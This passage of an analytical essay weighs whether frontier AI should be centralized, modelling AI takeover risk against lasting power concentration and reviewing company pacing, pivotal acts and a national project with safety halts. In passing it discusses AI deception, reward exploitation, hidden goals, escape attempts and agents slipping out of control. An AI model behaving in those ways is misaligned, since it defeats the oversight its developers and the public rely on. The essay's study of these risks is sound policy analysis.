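| One project, weak checks | 15% | 25% | 25.6 |
| One project, strong checks | 15% | 12.5% | 20.3 |

Merging the projects under weak checks makes matters worse by 1.6 points, but strengthening the checks on the merged project then improves them by 5.3. Strong checks might reduce safety somewhat, for instance if giving courts their own copies of the models made theft easier. With these numbers, a merged project with strong checks could lose four of its five points of safety and still be better than one with weak checks, though it would then be no better than having several projects.

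The ratio of 1.9 for a project with strong checks is very sensitive to small errors in c₁, because the bracket is close to zero when a single project adds little to the chance of power concentration. If c₁ were 15% instead of 12.5%, the ratio would fall to about 1.05. If c₁ were below 9.4%, centralizing would be better at any r. The expected loss is less sensitive. At an r of 0.5, raising c₁ from 12.5% to 15% increases it by only about one point.

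Whether the trade breaks even also depends on how concentrated AI development would be without a merger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of allied governments and companies, and concedes that it would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". If four projects already carried a 20% chance of lasting power concentration and one carried 25%, the ratio in the first case would be 0.95 rather than 0.38. But four developers with similar AI can check one another, and merging them would remove that check, so it may raise the chance by more than five percentage points.

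### Where published estimates fall

Published estimates of AI takeover risk mostly describe the current path, with several competing companies. Some of the highest recent estimates come from Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the chance of takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a lecture in which he called takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow development, but said the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even then.

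Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a lower figure over a longer period. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he sees about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, although he considers current risks low. AI could take over without killing everyone, so his estimate for takeover should be at least as high. He was responding to a colleague who had resigned in protest. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he agreed with the colleague and said Anthropic had no plan yet.

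The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, is close to the top of the range. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's view that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would probably end in human extinction. It also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who once called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable and another time put the existential threat at more than 50%. The gap between his estimates shows how uncertain even experts are about these numbers.

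These estimates aren't enough to work out a break-even ratio, because they don't include how much a single project would reduce the chance of AI takeover. Even if that chance is extremely high, as MIRI believes, centralizing may or may not be worthwhile. Suppose the chance is 95% with several projects. If a single project used the same methods and the chance stayed at 95%, centralizing would only add a risk of human misuse. If the single project cut the chance to 90%, the ratio would be 2.5.

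Christiano comes closest to estimating how much misalignment risk would fall, since he compares full speed with a slowdown by governments. Suppose a slowdown lowered his 50% estimate to 30%. If that required a single project, with c rising from 10% to 25%, the break-even ratio would be 1.6. If several developers could slow down together and c stayed at 10%, the ratio would be 10. Most of Christiano's argument supports slowing down, and it supports centralizing only if a slowdown requires a merger. He also told Patel that no current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, so a single project might need much more than a few extra months.

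Surveys have the same gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, lists competition between developers and the centralization of power as separate risks. It compares business as usual with a world that adopts pragmatic safety measures. An expert could rate both risks as severe without a view on how much one would rise if governments removed the other.

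Forethought is one of the few groups to have taken a position on centralization itself. In its 2024 note, Davidson and Hadshar say a single western project would probably be net bad because it would concentrate power, but they call the question very uncertain and tell readers not to be confident that centralizing would be good. They put the risk from misalignment below 10%, lower than many researchers do, and say they have not modeled how it compares with the risk from concentrated power.

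The formula fits their verdict. If c rose from 10% to 25%, a project that cut the chance of AI takeover from 10% to zero would have a break-even ratio of only about 0.6. Davidson argues that r could well be above 1, and Forethought expects centralizing to reduce the chance of AI takeover only slightly. For someone who sets r at 1 and starts from an 8% chance of takeover, a single project would have to halve that chance and keep c₁ below about 14% to be worthwhile.

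One reader objected that the conclusion depends on the low estimate of misalignment risk. This is partly right, because if the chance of AI takeover were 50%, there would be room for a large reduction. But Forethought could accept the higher estimate and keep its conclusion if it still believed that racing by China and good regulation of several companies would leave a single project with little advantage.

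Forethought also lists developments that could prove it wrong. The next table matches each one to the part of the formula it would change.

| What might turn out to be true | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Only a single project can protect its models from theft | Raises the risk with several projects |
| Regulation cannot slow the race between western companies | Raises m₀ |
| China does not speed up much in response | Lowers m₁ |
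| A single project can be made to share its AI and prevent coups | Lowers c₁ |
| AI takeover, or the spread of devastating weapons, is likelier than Forethought thinks | Leaves more risk for a single project to remove |
| A very good single project is achievable, or only bad versions of several projects are | Lowers m₁ and c₁, or raises m₀ and c₀ |
| Centralization is coming anyway | Removes the choice, and leaves only the design of the project |

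The optimist about human rulers gives unchecked rule a 1% to 10% chance of ending very badly. If "very badly" means about as bad as AI takeover, and other outcomes lose little value, r is at most about 0.1, well below the 0.38 in the first case. This optimist still considers obedient superintelligence a bad bet, because malevolent people, though rare in general, are more common among the powerful.

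### Risks and costs outside the formula

The formula covers AI takeover and lasting power concentration, but a single project could also change the risk of other catastrophes. 80,000 Hours points out that terrorists would find it much harder to get AI help with biological weapons if only one actor had dangerous AI. The threat of war between great powers would also end if one country held all the power.

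One can include these effects by adding the fall in any other catastrophic risk to the top of the fraction, which ignores the small chance of two catastrophes at once. In the first case, if centralizing also cut by 3 points the chance of a terrorist catastrophe as bad as AI takeover, the break-even ratio would rise from 0.38 to 0.60. If it also raised the chance of an equally bad war by 4 points, the ratio would drop to 0.30.

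The argument that centralization reduces the risk of terrorism is more convincing than the argument that it reduces the risk of war. If even one kind of weapon is much easier to build than to defend against, giving everyone unrestricted superintelligence could be fatal. But several developers can also restrict dangerous uses, as they already do, unless one of them publishes its weights. And a single project would prevent misuse by keeping its best models to itself, which is also a reason to expect a higher c₁. Centralization would reduce the risk of war only after one country had won the AI race. Until then, a national project might give its rivals a reason to attack.

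80,000 Hours says it is unclear whether concentrating power would increase or reduce the other risks from AI overall. It adds that regulation, international agreements and better alignment methods could reduce the same risks, so the choice is not simply between a benevolent dictatorship and catastrophe. Some measures address both misalignment and concentrated power. For instance, an audit for hidden goals can expose a misaligned model or one with a secret loyalty.

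The formula also treats every future without a catastrophe as equally good. Forethought worries that even without a dictatorship, concentrated power would leave fewer people able to influence the future, and that humanity would explore fewer ways of living and reason together about them less carefully. These losses are small compared with AI takeover, but they would occur in most futures. If a single project made every otherwise good future 2% worse, the ratio in the first case would fall from 0.38 to 0.28.

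### The value of waiting

Several projects can merge later, but splitting up a single project would be much harder. Its leaders would have better AI than anyone trying to split it, and 80,000 Hours notes that strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting. If waiting would bring useful evidence, a choice that is hard to undo should meet a higher standard than having the better expected result today.

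Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and r is 0.5. If alignment is hard, a single project cuts the chance of AI takeover from 40% to 25%. If it is easy, the chance is 2% either way. As before, c is 10% with several projects and 25% with one. The expected losses, in points, are as follows.

| Arrangement | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several projects | 43.0 | 6.9 | 25.0 |
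| One project | 34.4 | 14.3 | 24.3 |
| Wait, then merge only if alignment is hard | 34.4 | 6.9 | 20.6 |

Someone who had to choose today would narrowly prefer a single project, but waiting for the answer would be better than choosing now. Even if the evidence were correct only 80% of the time, the expected loss from waiting would be about 22.2, still lower than from an immediate merger.

Waiting also risks acting too late. In this example, it is still the better choice unless, if alignment is hard, there is more than an 85% chance that the merger comes too late to help. With an r of 0.2, that threshold falls to 24%. Christiano told Patel that there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. If a merger took a year, waiting could then easily be too risky for people who are not very worried about human rulers, but people who worry more should still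 wait.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a project measure how hard alignment is, set clear indicators of progress, and halt if it is not on track. Persistent deception, or models that keep exploiting flaws in their training, would suggest that alignment is hard. Methods that prevent such behavior and keep working as models grow would suggest that it is easier. The proposal assumes that a single project already exists, but separate companies could collect the same evidence and use it to decide whether to create one. The evidence is likely to be weakest about superintelligence, because researchers can study only existing systems.

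A gradual merger could preserve some of the value of waiting. Under the plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the remaining private and national developers would join the allied partnership fully only if it progressed satisfactorily. Governments could see whether the partnership's checks worked while other developers still existed. This test would be less useful if the partnership already had priority access to most advanced chips, because its competitors would weaken in the meantime.

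### Estimates that move together

Estimating each probability separately and putting the averages into the formula can give the wrong answer, because some of them depend on how good the government is. A capable, law-abiding government would probably run a single project more safely, keep better checks on it, and leave it with better leaders. A bad government would do worse on all three. In the next example, the government is equally likely to be good or bad. With several projects, m₀ is 20% and c₀ is 10% in both cases.

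| | Good government | Bad government | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover with one project | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Power concentration with one project | 12.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| r | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Expected loss with one project | 11.1 | 35.0 | 23.1 |
| Expected loss with several projects | 20.8 | 24.0 | 22.4 |

The average probabilities are the same as in the first case, so the break-even ratio is still 0.38. The average r is 0.3, which is below that ratio, and the formula therefore favors centralizing, with an expected loss of 21.4. But the true expected loss from centralizing is 23.1, which makes several projects better. The formula underestimates the loss because averages don't reflect that lasting power concentration is most likely under the government that would produce the worst rulers.

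Centralizing roughly halves the expected loss under the good government and raises it by nearly half under the bad one. A voter or official who could tell which kind of government was in charge would therefore learn more from that than from a better estimate of the average risk. However, a centralized project outlasts the government that creates it, so a country could set one up under good leaders and later hand it to bad ones.

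A sudden intelligence explosion would leave less time for alignment and could also put one company far ahead, so anyone who becomes convinced that one is coming should raise their estimates of both m₀ and c₀. Both changes favor centralizing, unless the explosion is too fast for a single project to make use of its freedom from competition.

### Who makes the estimate

The people best placed to centralize AI development may expect to lead the resulting project, and they are likely to trust themselves. Suppose a chief executive accepts the figures in the first case but thinks that c₁ would be 12.5% under their own leadership and 40% under a rival's. The break-even ratio is then 1.9 for the executive's own project and 0.19 for the rival's. Executives at several companies could each make this estimate and conclude that there should be a single project, but only if they lead it.

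If any of several groups could start a merger, the group with the most favorable estimate is likely to move first, and the most favorable of several estimates is usually too favorable. A group that is alone in wanting to go ahead should take the others' reluctance as evidence that its own estimate is too favorable.

Fear can distort the estimate even when the danger is real. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by someone who works on AI safety, notes that governments have often used threats to justify taking away people's freedoms. There really were many Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. The essay judges that the loss of freedom was not worth it in either case. In the formula, officials could be right about m₀ and still exaggerate how much their measures would reduce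 it. These cases differ from an AI takeover, however, because a country can recover from a terrorist attack and reconsider its laws afterwards.

Other people have reasons to err in the opposite direction. A company that would lose its independence in a merger benefits from believing that competition is harmless. Specialists may also overrate the danger they study, whether that is misalignment (Christiano) or AI-enabled coups (Davidson and Hadshar). None of this shows that a particular estimate is wrong, but it is a reason to ask how the estimate would change if someone else were in charge.

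A supporter of centralizing can test for this bias by imagining the project under a leader they distrust. In the chief executive example, someone who thought the two leaders equally likely to end up in charge should use a c₁ of about 26%, which gives a break-even ratio of 0.35. That is close to the rival's 0.19 and far below the executive's 1.9.

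## A decisive lead by one company

A company far enough ahead of its rivals could slow down without a merger, a treaty or a new law. Some people who worry about misalignment therefore want a safety-minded company to take the lead and use it to proceed more cautiously. They can work for such a company or invest in it now, without waiting for a government to agree. But the company has to race to get its lead, and its leaders then have to give some of it up voluntarily.

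### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if one came close to AGI first. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. The company would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

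A promise like this could make a short lead much more useful. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a runner-up that would gladly help the winner has hardly any enmity. With a lead of 0.1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.1 cuts the chance of disaster from 90% to zero. If enmity stayed at 1, the leader would need a lead ten times as large to be equally safe.

But OpenAI kept a lot of discretion. Its own leaders would decide whether the other project shared their values and took safety seriously. In a close race, they could also say that OpenAI was as near to AGI as anyone, so there was no project ahead of it to assist.

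OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) presented the promise as part of a structure that would keep the company's incentives sound. The structure also capped shareholders' returns, so that the company would not risk deploying something catastrophic in pursuit of unlimited profit. OpenAI has since restructured as a for-profit company and ended the cap. It also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026).

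The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 do not include the charter's promise to stop competing. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The principles don't mention the charter, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, quotes a blog post in which Altman compares AGI to a "ring of power" and says the only solution is to share it so widely that no one has the ring. This view gives him a reason not to step aside, because doing so would help the leading company keep the ring.

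### Anthropic's reasons for working at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders defend building frontier AI as a middle way. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. A careful company that succeeds commercially can show that companies can afford to be careful and get others to compete on safety.

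In his November essay, Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He wants to influence other companies, so he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He admits that a leading company has more of this influence but also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example, and that rivals copy both the racing and the example. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low, so he thinks the example doesn't justify the racing, particularly since a company in second place can also set one.

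Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of AI takeover is 20% if the safety-minded company stays out of the race, 22% if it joins and speeds up the race without gaining a long lead, and 10% if it gains a long lead and uses it well. Joining would then reduce the risk only if the company had more than a one-in-six chance of gaining such a lead. If it used the lead so timidly that the risk fell only to 18%, it would need more than an even chance. These figures leave out any good influence on rivals. If that influence outweighed the effect of the extra speed, joining would reduce the risk even if the company never led.

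### What companies have done with a lead

Anthropic had a lead in early 2026 and gave up part of it. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had its first Mythos-class models, then its most capable, in February. It let only a small group of partners working on cyber defense use them until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking and released them generally. Amodei wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. In October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The wait therefore took up about half of the eight months before a Chinese model came close.

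Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it does not pause development. The risk of AI takeover also depends on how a company uses its models internally, and Anthropic did not slow that use. The share of its research led by AI agents rose steeply between February and August.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thinks Anthropic mainly wants to reach superintelligence first. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！* (2026), summarizes his evidence, which includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, a secret team designing chips, and quiet changes to the company's safety commitments. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, responded with nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and made AI safer. Both lists could be accurate. A company that plans to slow down later has to buy chips and improve its models now, as does one that never plans to,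 so outsiders can't tell them apart until the lead is long enough to allow a slowdown.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model. The company moved it from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

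Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes this commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei calls it an experiment and "a first small step", and would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

### How much time these measures gain

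The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. This is the median result from many simulations of how AI progress speeds up as AI does more of the research. The simulations use different assumptions because the inputs are very uncertain.

The estimate is far below six weeks because, as Lifland notes, the company delays the training run without stopping its research. Researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the run that starts in January can use those improvements. They lose time only because they have to wait longer for a better AI assistant. If that made research 6% slower for 42 days, for example, the company would lose about two and a half days. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the delay.

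The 14-day wait would gain more time if Anthropic applied it to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much repeated waits would delay superintelligence. The other estimates in the table are Lifland's medians.

| Wait before a new model does AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
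|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Even these delays are short, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a 14-day wait would gain about a tenth of a year.

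Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He says Amodei is offering to slow to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop. Lifland also wants much more than the 14-day wait but welcomes it, partly as practice for longer waits.

The training delay may be worth more than the figure of two or three days suggests. It was mainly meant to improve security and alignment, and if a thief copied the new model's weights, Anthropic could lose its whole lead. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", and six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But a company that keeps doing research during those weeks does not really give up half of its lead, and it does not gain six weeks of safety either.

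Many employees of frontier AI companies doubt that one company can slow down much by itself. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. This is good evidence about companies with short leads. No company has had a lead of a year or more, so nobody knows whether a company with that long a lead would use it to work on safety.

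### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, rejects this strategy. In his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he asked safety-minded staff to quit. He writes that each American company believes it must reach self-improving AI first because only it would use the technology morally. In his view, none of them is prepared to build such AI safely, and their safety teams are not slowing the race enough because safety work sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model.

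Bengio acknowledges that staff have better information and more resources inside the companies than outside. If the most careful people left, the company that gained a long lead would also have fewer employees who wanted to use that lead for safety. But safety researchers also help their employer race, because they make its models easier to sell and its promises easier to believe.

The case for staying is strongest for people who can change a major decision, such as whether to delay a training run, and weaker for people whose work mainly makes the next model more reliable. Bengio has an interest in recruiting people who leave, because he would like them to join organizations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. But unlike a frontier company, LawZero can offer them safety work at an organization that has no shareholders.

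### When the lead runs out

Even if a careful company used its whole lead to pause for nine months and solve alignment, a rival could cause a catastrophe by building a misaligned superintelligence soon afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed that the first developer with an aligned AI should use it for a "pivotal act" that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His best-known example is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He chose it to show how much power such an act would require, not as a plan.

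A pivotal act would turn a temporary lead into lasting control over who can build AI. It would also have to work the first time. An AI able to stop every other developer could probably take over the world if its alignment were faulty, and the company would have little chance to test beforehand how it behaves with that much power.

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that even planning a pivotal act is harmful. Other developers and governments have good reason to fear a company that intends to shut down its rivals by force. They may race harder, share less safety research, or try to stop the company first. A company cannot reasonably ask competitors to trust it while it prepares to disable their computers. Keeping the plan secret would make things worse if anyone found out.

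Critch also thought the argument for pivotal acts contains a mistake. Even if someone needs to stop dangerous AI projects, it does not follow that the company with the first powerful AI has to do it alone. The company could use its AI to produce convincing evidence of the danger, or better tools for monitoring chips, and governments could then make and enforce the rules. Many institutions would share the decision, and some could object if the company was wrong.

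Defenders of pivotal acts reply that governments might ignore the evidence or act too late. Events in 2026 partly support both sides. After companies lost control of AI agents in several incidents, the UN Security Council met to discuss the danger, and Bengio reports that Altman and Amodei gave speeches much like his own. But he does not expect sufficient regulation in time. The evidence has at least led governments to pay attention, and a company with a long lead could give them more time to respond. MIRI itself now campaigns for an international agreement to halt superintelligence development.

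### Who would hold the power

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the head of the leading company set the pace. Jasper Jackson made a similar argument in the newsletter that published Bengio's letter, after OpenAI scrapped a model called Astra 6.1. Jackson thought this looked like the right decision but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it.

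If a company built AGI first, its chief executive, its board or its largest shareholders would probably control it. Forethought argues that none of them should have that much political power. AGI that obeyed the chief executive would probably make that person an autocrat. AGI that answered to the company as a whole would be safer, but the chief executive might outwit the board, make a deal with the largest shareholders, or start ignoring both. Even if the company's rules held, its largest shareholders would ultimately be in charge, and they are a small part of society.

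Corporate governance mostly protects owners from dishonest or incompetent managers, and it relies on outside courts to enforce the rules. It was not designed to govern a company with a decisive lead in AI. Shareholders who dislike a company's decisions can sell their shares, but the public could not opt out of decisions that such a company made for the whole world.

A board can't always control its chief executive, even when it has the legal right to dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most of the employees threatened to move to Microsoft, the largest investor, and he was back within five days. The board couldn't run the company without its staff. If AI did most of the work, employees would lose that influence. A board might then find it easier to remove a chief executive, but only if the AI obeyed the board.

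Shareholders may not stop a company from being careful, at least when it gives up little by doing so. Anthropic is now publicly traded, and Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the training delay. Investors might react differently to a year's pause that made the company lose its lead.

Companies can also start to govern without anyone planning it. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* describes a policy under which Anthropic could secretly give users worse answers if they seemed to be training competing AI. The company reversed the policy after researchers complained. The essay objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make, and adds that "good intentions are not a governance system". Anthropic had competitors when it reversed the policy, and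 a company far ahead of its rivals would have less reason to respond to such complaints.

The best argument for leaving the lead with a company is that a government can restrain a company more easily than it can restrain itself. Forethought accepts part of this argument, even though it prefers a government-led project. A government already has an army, can monitor the company, and can threaten to take control if the company becomes too powerful. If a government runs the project, only other countries have comparable power to restrain it from outside.

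A company with worse leaders could still be safer than a government project if outsiders are better able to stop it from seizing power. Suppose a company's leaders have a 10% chance of trying to seize lasting power, and the government would stop four out of five attempts. The risk of a successful seizure is then 2%. Suppose the leaders of a government project have only a 5% chance of trying, but courts and legislators would stop only two out of five attempts. The risk is then 3%, so the company is safer even though its leaders are twice as likely to try. If the company hid its plans well enough that the government stopped only three out of five attempts, the company's risk would rise to 4% and the government project would be safer.

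The argument works only while the government is stronger than the company and willing to oppose it. Officials might depend on the company's AI to understand what the company was doing, or a president might prefer to share the company's power. A long lead makes both problems worse, because no other company could offer the government equally good AI. The government would therefore have to act before the company's advantage became decisive, while the danger was still easy to dispute. Forethought expects a government to step in eventually, but worries that it would then rush to set up its own project.

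## A single national project

The United States government could take charge of frontier AI before any company's lead became decisive. The best-known plan for this comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

In Aschenbrenner's plan, the leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The researchers would not have to become government employees. He compares the arrangement to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the cloud companies that supply their computing power.

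Aschenbrenner thinks only a government could keep Chinese spies from stealing the models. He also expects private companies to race through an intelligence explosion, because they could use part of the American lead to work on safety only if they coordinated. He thinks regulation would be too slow when the situation changed every week. Officials might have to decide whether to delay a training run by three months because safety tests were ambiguous, just as they received intelligence reports that China had stolen the current model. He isn't confident that a government project would make such decisions well, but he trusts startups even less.

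His best argument is that an elected government should command superintelligence, because it would at first be the most powerful weapon in the world and democracies put weapons under elected governments. The United States restrains its use of nuclear weapons through laws, courts and officers who would refuse illegal orders, not by letting several companies own rival arsenals. Those institutions are centuries old, whereas the special boards and charters of AI companies failed the first time they were tested.

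But AI, unlike a nuclear arsenal, could replace the officers and officials who might refuse an order, so the institutions Aschenbrenner relies on would be weakest when the project was most powerful. He also says the government must be in charge whichever administration is in office, which makes no allowance for a bad one.

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal, recommending a program like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites this as one of a growing number of calls for government involvement, and says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. The recommendation and the paper are both mainly about beating China. A project with that aim might still work on safety, but its leaders would have been hired to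 build AGI quickly.

### Who would decide

Government control of AI comes in degrees. At one end, officials buy models under ordinary contracts. In a public-private partnership, they also help set goals and pay for some of the work. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which Adam Thierer wrote for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls government stakes and profit-sharing "soft" nationalization and outright ownership "hard" nationalization. Thierer cites reports that Trump administration officials have held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about such stakes.

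A government could also create a single project without buying anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept defense contracts and control who gets scarce supplies. If the project took all the computing power needed to train frontier models, nobody else could train them. Lawyers disagree about whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts.

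Most proposals don't spell out who would make which decisions, so the table shows the most likely division.

| Arrangement | Who decides on training | Who decides on release | Who decides on government and military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Each company | Each company | Officials, within the contract's terms |
| Public-private partnership | Companies, toward goals agreed with officials | Companies, within agreed limits | Officials |
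| Half ownership | Each company's board, with a large government vote | The same board | Officials and the board |
| Merged joint venture | The venture's managers, under officials | Officials at first, and private companies once the danger has passed | The president and the military |
| Full nationalization | A government agency | The same agency | The president and the military |

Only a merger puts all frontier training in one project. Full nationalization would probably lead to a merger, but a government could own five companies and keep them separate. The companies might still race less than they do now, because an owner of all five gains little when one overtakes another.

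A government can also control the speed of development while leaving training to companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes one such proposal from the AI Futures Project. The United States and China would monitor each other's data centers and set a shared limit on how capable models could become, and existing companies would train models below that limit. Unlike an American merger, this plan depends on a deal with China.

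### A project designed to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a national AGI project safer if the government centralizes development, but takes no position on whether it should. Her three starting principles are that the project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly, and plan from the beginning for what happens after AGI. That plan should include how to use a decisive advantage without violence and without taking away other countries' sovereignty. She admits that this may be impossible, in which case diplomacy should come first.

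The project would track jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, along with the signs of difficulty mentioned earlier, such as persistent deception. Different teams would pursue different approaches to safety, since nobody knows which will succeed. Internal auditors would try to show how each approach could fail. Another team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every major stage. That team would not help decide what to do about the risk, so a wish to go ahead would be less likely to affect its estimates.

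Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones, and whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew by a set factor. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, OpenAI used a factor of two for its own tests, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six. During a hundredfold increase, OpenAI's factor would trigger six rounds of tests and Google DeepMind's would trigger two.

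Any member of the project's technical staff could immediately stop a training run by notifying a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model so that it couldn't manipulate them. Keeping the run stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people, within hours if the threat was credible. The president could also order a halt.

Other halts would be automatic. Work on each model would stop before and after pretraining, before anyone in the project used it, and before it gained access to new systems or data. To continue, the model's developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is below a set limit. Nuclear regulators already ask for something similar from reactor designers, who must show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

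The developers would have to prove that a model was safe, and Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet do this for models much more advanced than today's. Following her rules would therefore delay AGI until researchers made breakthroughs, and she thinks the project should accept that delay.

A board of civilian technical experts would judge the safety cases, with legal power from Congress to forbid training or internal use. Elected officials and diplomats would decide how to use AI strategically. She bases the board partly on the one that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities, which has up to five members. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can belong to one party. Her AGI board would need a supermajority to let an AI model past a checkpoint. With five members that means at least four votes, so the president's party could not approve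 a dangerous model by itself.

### Whether a government would keep to the design

A single project could keep to strict rules more easily than competing companies can. Anthropic, for example, said in its 2024 safety policy that it might lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A merged project would face that pressure only from abroad, but Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that fear of being overtaken could still lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe when tests were inconclusive.

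Pressure to win would also make the four checkpoints less useful than they look. Suppose the board had a 50% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model at each checkpoint. If its mistakes were independent, the model would pass all four only about 6% of the time. But if the board approved the model at the first checkpoint because it feared China, it would probably have the same fear at the next three, and the chance of the model passing all four could be close to 50%.

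A government that wanted to win would probably keep the parts of the design that caused little delay, such as reports, audits and protection for staff who raise concerns. It might also accept a pause of a few weeks after an obvious warning, such as a model trying to escape. It seems much less likely to accept an indefinite halt because nobody could prove the next model safe. A president who wanted to avoid such a halt could appoint more compliant board members or ask Congress to change the law.

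The design is more believable if the American lead is comfortable or China stops too. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to prepare for China stopping. If the project had to pause, the government would tell China, share verifiable evidence of the danger, and propose a treaty. She would also separate the analysts who track Chinese progress from the people building AGI, because the builders might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster.

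### What happened in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the usual model for a national AI project, but it is a discouraging example for anyone who wants such a project to stop.

The Manhattan Project was slow to start. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but the first government committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, and a full-scale program did not start until December 1941. Aschenbrenner uses this history to show that governments act late but then decisively. The delay lasted more than two years, much longer than any lead American AI companies have over China today.

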